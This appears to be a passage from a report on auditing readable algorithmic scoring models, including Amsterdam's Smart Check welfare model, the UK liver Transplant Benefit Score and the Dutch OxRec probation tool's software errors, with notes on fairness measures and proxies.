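KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race terms. For kidney patients, the remaining arguments are about enforcement, drug doses and compensation.

In 2025, the OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee proposed requiring programmes to document how they confirm each candidate's race and which records they search, and to tell candidates the result. Hospitals have to record race carefully to undo the harm from a race term. The committee also discussed how to avoid excluding people of mixed background.

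The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called in June for doctors to replace the much older Cockcroft-Gault equation with the 2021 equation when setting drug doses. Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, so searching the formula for one would find nothing. One objection to it is that its developers used data from only 249 people, all white men, which the formula doesn't show.

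The argument over compensation has reached the courts. Riley's *Organ Network, Hospital Sued Over Racial Kidney Criteria* (2026) reports that in July a kidney patient brought a proposed class action in Washington state against a Seattle hospital operator and the United Network for Organ Sharing. Riley's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* (2026) reports that by September the network was asking to leave the case because, it said, its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores. Whatever its legal merit, that argument points to a limit of reading. A threshold of 20 looks neutral to someone who doesn't also read the equation that produced the score, which contained the race term.

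### The Austrian job-seeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort unemployed people by their chance of finding work and spend most of its budget for training and similar help on the middle group. People with good chances would mostly manage alone, and people with poor chances would get cheaper support.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, who developed the score, published an example of the formula in 2018. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether someone will have at least three months of work in the next seven. Being a woman subtracts 0.14 from the log odds. Having to care for someone subtracts another 0.15, but only for women. Being 50 or older subtracts 0.70, and having a health impairment subtracts 0.67.

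Critics could object to the weights for sex and care without any data because the weights were in print, and the dispute began within days of the press noticing them. The effect on women is harder to work out. A man whose terms add up to 0.75 would have a 68% chance of work, above the 66% cutoff for the top group. A woman with the same record who cares for a child would score 0.46, a 61% chance, which would put her in the middle group, where she would get more help than he does. But a woman whose lower score moved her from the middle group to the bottom one would lose help. For the bottom group, the service used a separate forecast of six months' work within two years, with a cutoff of 25%.

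So the same minus sign could help some women and hurt others. To find out which effect was larger, someone would have to count the women near each cutoff.

Johannes Kopf, one of the heads of the service, replied that the weights reflected how the labour market treats women, not the service's opinion of them. He and other defenders added that caseworkers could overrule the score and that the service had a separate policy of favouring women in its spending. Kopf's point about the weights is partly right. If the developers had left sex out, the score would have overstated women's chances, and no employer would have hired more women as a result.

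The service needs to know who would benefit most from training, and as in the pneumonia case, predicting the outcome isn't enough to determine that. Someone with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from a course than someone with a 50% chance.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the service to stop using the system in August 2020 because it lacked an adequate legal basis. The appeals reached the country's highest administrative court.

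### When race is not an input

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is an influential audit of a commercial medical score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. The score didn't use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year from insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs.

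The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The score was fair as a prediction of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same medical costs.

The researchers then counted patients' chronic conditions instead of their costs. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that level, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients were sicker at the same score because hospitals and doctors had spent less on them, about $1,800 a year less than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

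To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of records, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that sold the score then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

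If the company had published all the formula's weights, a reader would have seen that diagnoses, prescriptions and past spending raise the score, which is sensible in a forecast of cost. No single weight would have looked wrong, because the fault was in the choice of target, which isn't a term in the formula.

A single sentence in the documentation saying that the model predicts cost could have made a reader suspicious. That suspicion would have been a good guess, but it wouldn't have shown the size of the problem or persuaded a company to change its product.

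Counting outcomes could also have missed the bias, because an auditor who compared the predictions only with the recorded target would have found none, as with arrest records. The audit worked because the researchers also had data on health, an outcome the developers hadn't used.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Amsterdam case allows a more direct comparison because the city had both a readable model and an outcome audit. The model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations.

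Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the most detailed account. The newsroom, which had earlier investigated Rotterdam's welfare model, obtained the code and model for Amsterdam's Smart Check through a public records request. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, and it sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, lists some of the inputs, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The inputs did not include nationality, sex or age. The city also tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postal codes, and it removed some variables after a council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected.

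The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled each case as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that the label left room for interpretation.

In the first test, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and human experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged. The results did not affect the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

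Other inputs may have acted as proxies for nationality. For example, someone who had recently arrived may have had an unusual number of registered addresses or few savings in the country. The curves don't show how many addresses non-Dutch applicants had, or how many of those applicants filled in their forms correctly.

The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which developers rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

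### How the choice of fairness measure mattered

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published the error rates of the original model, which come to the following figures for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
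| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that should fall equally on each group. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants.

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The city rejected this measure as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. If the city had used it, the same model with the same curves would have seemed to need the opposite correction. The dispute over COMPAS had already made the conflict between such measures well known.

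The city's measure also has a weakness, because it counts wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in a group rather than of those who needed no investigation. About 403 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 in 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 137 per 1,000 in both groups, it would have met the city's standard, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. The last row of the table shows this chance, which is what matters to someone who has filled in the form correctly.

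### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In an invented example, the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom had made serious errors, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom had. The analyst gives a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western cases with errors and the 40 non-Western cases without them, and a weight of 0.83 to the rest. Each of the four groups then counts as 50 cases, so nationality is unrelated to errors in the weighted data.

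Nationality is still not an input to the algorithm. But an input such as the number of addresses can no longer get a high weight just because it separates Western from non-Western applicants.

In testing, this made wrongful flags about equally common in the Western and non-Western groups, and in the Dutch and non-Dutch ones, as the city wanted. The city had not tried to correct other differences, so men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes had grown, and that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, had become worse off by comparison. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

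Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. An outcome audit can miss harm to a small group, such as the asthmatics in a hospital trial, if nobody thinks to count that group separately.

Amsterdam was satisfied with Smart Check. In the model's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city claims that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the claim and gives no results from the pilot.

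### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed to meet the city's main goals, which were fewer investigations and a higher share that found something. Investigations went up, and the share that found something was barely different from the caseworkers' rate. The accounts disagree about how good that comparison is. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

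Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the test. Staff may also have judged applications differently in the pilot, where their decisions affected real people. That could change the measured bias, because a flag counts as wrong only if staff decide the application was fine. The pilot's errors were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, which fits this second explanation but doesn't prove it.

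Chance might also explain at least the difference between men and women. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would then mean 146 women wrongly flagged and 120 men, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 13. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives no margins of error for these gaps.

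Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, said the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

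### What the curves could and could not show

The audit exposed the first bias and its reversal by counting errors in each group. Nobody predicted the reversal by reading the curves, and neither account of the project describes anyone trying to.

The model's curves probably could not have revealed the bias that appeared in the pilot. The city reweighted the model before the pilot, and the same curves that looked fair in testing produced the opposite bias on new applicants a few months later. The change was therefore in the applicants or in the verdicts on them. Comparing the curves before and after reweighting could have shown which inputs had lost influence, and a reader who also knew how those inputs differed between groups could have estimated whom the model would flag more often. But identifying wrong flags requires knowing which flagged applications turned out to be sound, and the curves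 don't contain that information.

Reading the formula could have helped with the other failure. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Anyone who knows the 7% figure should worry if an EBM's baseline is near 50%. If 7% is roughly the true rate and nothing else differs, an applicant at the cutoff of 0.56 has about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cutoff was too low and thought it would have been easy to raise.

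Counting outcomes required data that few outsiders can get. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals, and although it saw no sign that anyone had altered them, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. By contrast, anyone with the model file could read the curves without asking the city for anything more.

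After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch citizens in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that this was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The report will have to rely on counting outcomes, because caseworkers have no formula that auditors could read.

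## Why did some published formulas run for years with serious faults?

Publishing a formula lets people check it but doesn't require anyone to. Two readable models ran for years with serious faults even though their formulas were public. British hospitals have used the first since 2018 to decide which patient to offer a donated liver. Dutch probation officers used the second from 2018 until February 2026 to estimate whether suspects and offenders would commit new crimes.

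Both are Cox regressions, which resemble logistic regression but predict how long it takes for something to happen. A Cox model starts from a baseline curve S₀(t), the share of reference patients who are still alive after time t. It adds up a patient's weighted inputs, measured as differences from the reference patient, and uses the total to bend the curve:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

A patient whose total is zero gets the baseline curve. A positive total makes the exponent larger than 1, so survival falls faster. When the model predicts reoffending, "survival" means not having reoffended.

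### How the liver score works

Until March 2018, donated livers in the UK went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme then introduced a national ranking, mainly for adults and for livers from brain-dead donors. It ranks most patients by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS).

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as the difference between two predictions:

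TBS = M2 − M1

M1 is the patient's predicted survival on the waiting list, and M2 is the predicted survival after a transplant of this particular liver. Both predictions stop at five years, or about 1,826 days. A patient predicted to live 300 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one scores 1,300, the difference. The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

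M1 and M2 each consist of two Cox models, one for patients with liver cancer and one for everyone else. The cancer models have extra inputs, such as the size and number of tumours. The original M1 came from the records of 3,859 patients without cancer and 660 with it.

### How cancer raised predicted survival

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported that M1 predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise similar patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

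Narayanan and colleagues compare this with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. In that model, a reader could see that asthma had its own negative weight, but the liver score has no weight for cancer because a cancer diagnosis moves the patient to a different model.

An invented example shows how sensible weights can still produce an absurd result. The reference patient without cancer has a level of 62 for bilirubin, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and a 60% chance of surviving two years on the list. The reference patient with cancer has a healthier liver, with a bilirubin of 22, and an 80% chance. Both models give the logarithm of bilirubin a weight of 0.5, so a higher level raises the predicted risk in both.

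A patient with a bilirubin of 62 and no cancer gets the first baseline, 60%. If the same patient has a tumour like the reference patient's, the second model applies, and the prediction is

0.80^exp(0.5 × ln(62/22)) = 0.80^1.68 = 0.69

The tumour raises the patient's predicted survival from 60% to 69%. Every weight in both models has the sign a doctor would expect, and the fault appears only when someone enters the same patient's data into both.

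The bilirubin levels in the example are the real reference values. Cancer patients often join the list because of a tumour rather than liver failure, so the two models learned from very different patients. In the original data, median bilirubin was 21 for cancer patients and 57 for the others.

Even single weights were hard to interpret. In the original M1 for patients without cancer, age has a hazard ratio of 0.85. A ratio below 1 normally means a lower risk of death, so this term alone would lower the predicted risk for older patients. But the score predicts that older patients die sooner, so other terms that involve age presumably outweigh it. NHS Blood and Transplant warns readers not to interpret an input's own ratio if the input also appears in terms that combine two inputs.

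### Who noticed, and how long the repair took

Entering one patient twice, with and without cancer, could have exposed the cancer fault. So could comparing the two baseline curves, which are as much a part of the model as its weights. Narayanan and colleagues' claim that the fault "can only be detected by simulating a patient population" is therefore too strong.

The people running the scheme first noticed the problem by counting offers. A monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few offers went to cancer patients, and in November 2019, 20 months after the launch, the scheme's Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group. The revised score came into use in 2022, so the fault took longer to repair than to notice. Attia and colleagues' paper appeared in 2023, and one of its authors, Ian Rowe, had sat on the working group.

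One reason for the delay was that the group found a second problem. The original models included the year a patient joined the list, and they treated all new patients as if they had joined in the earliest year, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The baseline curves varied a lot with the year the analysts chose.

In the companion results paper, NHS Blood and Transplant analysts simulated allocating 559 livers among 1,194 real patients from 2018–19, 21% of whom had cancer. Under the original settings, a cancer patient ranked first for only 26 livers. In the first ten simulations, which varied the baseline year and the records used, that number ranged from 13 to 131. These seemingly minor technical choices could therefore decide whether cancer patients were almost shut out or slightly favoured.

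The group couldn't tell from the records which baseline was right, because the model needed five-year curves and most patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years. It therefore replaced the observed baseline curves with simulated ones based on published survival rates. This is much like redrawing an EBM curve by hand and depends on the same kind of medical judgement. In the version the group recommended, cancer patients ranked first for 82 livers, or 15%.

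Some doctors defended the score in two letters to *The Lancet*, which a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarises. In one, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. In the other, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The critics replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023).

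Cancer patients live longer on the list on average, possibly because their livers are more stable. But the fault that Attia and colleagues reported appears when two patients have equally healthy livers and only one has a tumour, so more stable livers don't explain it. The risk of recurrence is a better argument for giving cancer patients a lower score, but that risk belongs in M2, the prediction after a transplant, and the fault was in M1.

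### The five-year cap

The five-year limit is part of the score's definition, so anyone who read a description of the scheme could find it. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group also pointed out that young adults would have to compete with all other adults for livers.

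An example shows why the group was right. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 more years with a transplant and three without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with a transplant and one year without. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains at most two years and the older one up to four, so the older patient gets the liver.

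A 2024 study that Narayanan and colleagues cite confirmed a severe bias against younger patients. It modelled the score using data on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. The older and younger groups were equally ill by the standard severity scores, but the medians for their predictions were very different:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
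| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, most patients of any age survive nearly the whole five years, so survival hardly differs between the groups. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore depends almost entirely on M1. The main argument for the new system was that it would predict the benefit of a transplant, but in practice the score mostly measures need.

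The cap is only part of the explanation, because M1 also predicts that equally ill younger patients will survive more than three times as long without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients survive longer on the list, but the size of the gap is less certain. M1's data come from a period when livers generally went to the sickest patients, who left the waiting-list records when their risk of death was highest. Treating them as ordinary survivors would make the waiting list look safer than it was, so here too treatment would hide a danger. The original models used statistical weights to correct for this, but nobody can be sure that the weights worked equally well at every age.

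The developers chose a five-year cap because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The 2022 revision kept the cap, and its simulations showed that repairing the cancer fault would make the age effect worse. Patients aged 17 to 49 had received 156 of 559 livers, but would get 131 of 556 under the recommended version. NHS Blood and Transplant noted the shift and attributed it to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older. The working group therefore knew about the change but did not treat it as a fault.

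Some patients learned of the score only by accident. Narayanan and colleagues recount a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeal. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, one of Attia's co-authors, and his team, which let her see how the score treated people of different ages without reading its weights.

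Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies. The scheme could collect data over a longer period, adjust the score until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or remove age from the inputs. They dislike the last option, though they think it would be easier to defend to the public. Removing age would stop the score from penalising youth directly, but the score would still not count the extra decades younger patients stand to gain.

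### Did the liver score save lives?

Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list than patients had before the scheme, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Several of the researchers had helped to run the scheme, but these are hard outcomes from a national registry and good evidence that the new system as a whole was better than the old one.

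The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence for the score itself, because the scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect some of the gain came from sending livers to very sick patients in regions where livers had been scarce.

The overall gain also doesn't refute the complaints. Deaths on the waiting list can fall while cancer patients rarely get offers, and counting deaths gives no extra weight to a patient who loses 40 years of life rather than ten. The evaluation measured the outcomes that the scheme was designed to improve. Similarly, an audit of the hospital cost score would have found it fair if it had looked only at cost.

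### OxRec in print

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and for violent offences. Researchers at Oxford fitted it to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and published the weights and formulas. The Dutch version uses 13 inputs, including age, sex, time in custody, drug misuse, income and neighbourhood.

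*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (January 2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), examines how the country's three probation organisations used the tool. Officers had to complete it for everyone they advised the courts about, around 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The result went into the officer's report to the prosecutor and judge, and the inspectors found references to it in 97 published court rulings.

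The inspectorate considers OxRec fairly easy to understand because each input either raises or lowers the risk. But it found that the software had never calculated the published formula correctly.

### What the software calculated

The inspectors compared the program code with the scientific papers and found three errors, all of them present since 2018.

1. The program had swapped the formulas for people who had been in custody and people who had not. It therefore underestimated the risk for former prisoners and overestimated it for everyone else.
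2. It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as if they had never been there. Because of the swap, these people got the right formula by accident.
3. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

The first two errors partly cancelled each other, so fixing only one would be risky. A programmer who corrected only the swap would have started applying the wrong formula to people with short stays in custody.

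The wrong drug weight changes predictions only slightly. In a Cox model, a weight of 0.571 multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.77, and 0.512 multiplies it by 1.67. Someone whose risk would be 30% without drug misuse would get a prediction of about 45% instead of 47%. An officer who saw either figure on the screen would have no reason to question it.

The software also left out two inputs from the original model. Officers could not record that a person had a severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the program assumed that nobody had one. This omission came from the Dutch validation study, which had no data on such illnesses. Leaving the input out may be acceptable when researchers test a model on a whole population, but it makes the model underestimate the risk of every person who has such an illness.

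The other missing input was migration background, which the probation service removed to avoid direct discrimination. The service instead gave everyone 30.75% of the input's weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The inspectorate says the service should have retrained the whole model without the input. That is debatable, because retraining could have moved part of the effect to neighbourhood and income, as dropping asthma moved its effect to wheezing. Giving everyone the same amount at least avoids this.

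The data also had problems. Eleven of the 13 inputs had different definitions in the Netherlands. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The tool's AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Dutch validation study, which used records from 2011 and 2012. That study also found that the tool greatly overestimated risk, so the developers lowered everyone's predictions by a constant factor but kept the Swedish weights.

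### How many people got the wrong category?

To estimate the effect of the errors and missing inputs, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, just over 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the published formula and once the way the Dutch software did, and compared the resulting risk categories.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
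|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software put about 21% of combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending. The report describes no weighting by how often each combination occurs, so a very rare kind of offender apparently counts as much as a common one, and the share of people put in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%.

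This could affect the results a lot. Three of the four possible values for time in custody mean six months or more. If each value counts equally, three quarters of the combinations describe people in that group, whose risk estimates the swap lowered. That may be why the inspectors found that the software underestimated general reoffending in 75% of combinations. But real probation clients include suspects and offenders who have never been to prison, and the swap raised their estimates. The simulation therefore shows that the errors could change someone's category, but it can't show how often they did, or whether most of the affected people were placed in too low a category.

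The inspectorate's press notice, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), raised the figure to "approximately a quarter". This may just be generous rounding, or the figure may include cases where either category was wrong. If errors in the two categories were independent, that share would be 1 − 0.788 × 0.942, or about 26%. Either way, the notice presented a share of possible combinations as a share of actual recommendations. A member of parliament then repeated the figure in a question to the government (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

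In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed how serious the errors were. He said his team had simulated 100,000 people and found that predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. He also said no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness. If the inspectors treated that illness as an ordinary yes-or-no input, half of their combinations had it, which would exaggerate the effect of leaving it out.

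There could still be large errors behind Fazel's average, because overestimates and underestimates may cancel out. In the inspectors' figures for general reoffending, the software was too low by an average of 4.9 percentage points in 75% of combinations and too high by 6.2 points in the rest. The typical error is therefore about 5 points, but the average difference is only about 2 points (0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.2). NL Times doesn't report which kind of average Fazel used, or whether it was for general or violent reoffending. For violent reoffending, the inspectors also found typical errors of only about 1 point.

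Fazel also rejected the charge that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying his team had adapted it for the Netherlands. This is only partly convincing, because the adaptation kept the Swedish weights.

Nobody can now work out how the errors affected individual cases. The government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), explains that officers combined the score with their own judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the government says that it knows of no case where the algorithm led to an unjustly harsher punishment, but this is little reassurance when nobody can trace the algorithm's effect.

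### The critic who read the formula

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck, an outsider who had read the published OxRec formula closely, warned that a person's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. Newspapers and members of parliament took up his criticism.

The probation service replied that the Dutch version didn't ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the neighbourhood score measured social and economic status. Neither explained why the score couldn't also be a proxy for ethnicity. The service added that the score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid observes that this small effect makes the score harder to justify, because the Dutch human rights institute accepts a likely proxy only if it substantially improves the model and meets other strict conditions. The institute also regards income level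 as a likely proxy. The Inspectie concluded that using the two inputs without meeting those conditions was unlawful.

The government has not fully accepted that conclusion. It told parliament in March 2026 that both inputs are related to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic. It said the probation service would remove them only if they caused unjustified discrimination.

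By the time of this argument in 2020, the software had been using the wrong formulas for two years. Van Dijck found a possible proxy by reading the published formula, but that formula was correct, so reading it couldn't have revealed the swap in the software.

### Why the probation service missed the errors

Officers had little chance of noticing the errors. The software gave them a percentage and a category but not the weights, so they couldn't tell which inputs had produced the result. They often never learned whether a person reoffended. A training podcast described their judgement without OxRec as being as reliable as tossing a coin, and they entered their final opinion immediately after the software displayed the score. That opinion matched the OxRec category in 78% of cases.

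The inspectors found no errors in the software for three other scores, which the service used for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. These scores add up whole-number points, and officers could see the points for each question. The simpler arithmetic and visible points may have helped, but the software did not calculate the combined result that the manuals call for when officers use more than one score.

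Managers were no better placed to find the faults, because no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms and knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations. The organisations had too few software tests to catch the errors and no plan to validate the model again. The people who ran the code did not check it against the formula. The original developers knew the formula best, but Fazel said that they had not been involved in the software.

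The inspectorate told the three boards about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. An earlier pause was not considered possible, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026). The service plans to verify all the software before using the tool again, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

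The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed four days after the pause, lists the tool as "In development" and says that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. It explains the purpose, inputs and category limits in detail and describes the weights as scientifically based, but it doesn't mention that the software had used a wrong weight or swapped the formulas.

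### The check that each fault needed

Comparing the code with the published paper would have caught the OxRec errors before launch. A tester could have calculated the risk by hand for one former prisoner and one person who had never been in custody, then entered both into the software. The two wrong answers would have exposed the swap. Finding the wrong drug weight would have required a third case and attention to small differences.

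That comparison would have found nothing wrong with the liver score, because there is no sign that its software departed from the formula. Finding the cancer fault called for tests on complete patient cases, changing one fact at a time and asking a doctor whether the prediction moved in a sensible direction. The developers ran simulations before the launch, and according to Narayanan and colleagues, the results already showed clear signs that the score did not meet its stated aims very well. Simulations are of little use unless someone also checks for results that make no medical sense.

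The patient group had already explained the problem with the five-year cap, so no further test was needed to find it. But nobody had a duty to investigate the warning and either change the score or publicly defend it. The same was true of van Dijck's warning about neighbourhoods. Both warnings came from outsiders who had only a public description to work from, but measuring how many people were affected required records that the transplant and probation services held. The probation service decided that there was no discrimination and, in the five years before the inspectorate's report, never measured whether it was right.

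## Do people who read a transparent model notice its faults?

In the best-known experiments on this question, people who saw a model's weights were slightly worse at catching its large errors than people who didn't. This gives some reason to doubt that the probation officers who used OxRec would have caught more of its errors if they had seen its weights, though the people in the experiments were pricing apartments rather than advising judges.

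### The apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. Its simplest version was

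price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used six more inputs but gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment in the study. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everything else was the same, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model explains 82% of the variation in prices, but it has a fault visible in its formula. A second and a third bathroom each add $350,000, even to an apartment with one bedroom. To exploit this, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula prices at about $1.5 million, compared with about $0.8 million if it had one bathroom.

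In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula were clearly better at guessing the prediction. But people who saw either formula corrected the absurd price less than people who saw none. The gaps below, in standard deviations, come from converting the paper's test statistics:

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | How much less people corrected the model if they saw its weights |
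|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two unusual apartments | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same two, labelled as unusual | 0.00 and 0.17 (not significant) |

These effects are small. At a gap of 0.35, a randomly chosen person who saw the weights has about a 60% chance of correcting the model less than a randomly chosen person who didn't see them. With no gap, the chance would be 50%.

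The results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were less consistent. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people who had no model came closer to the true price than people who had one. Seeing the weights made the final estimates even worse, although it did not significantly change how far people departed from the model.

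### Too much information?

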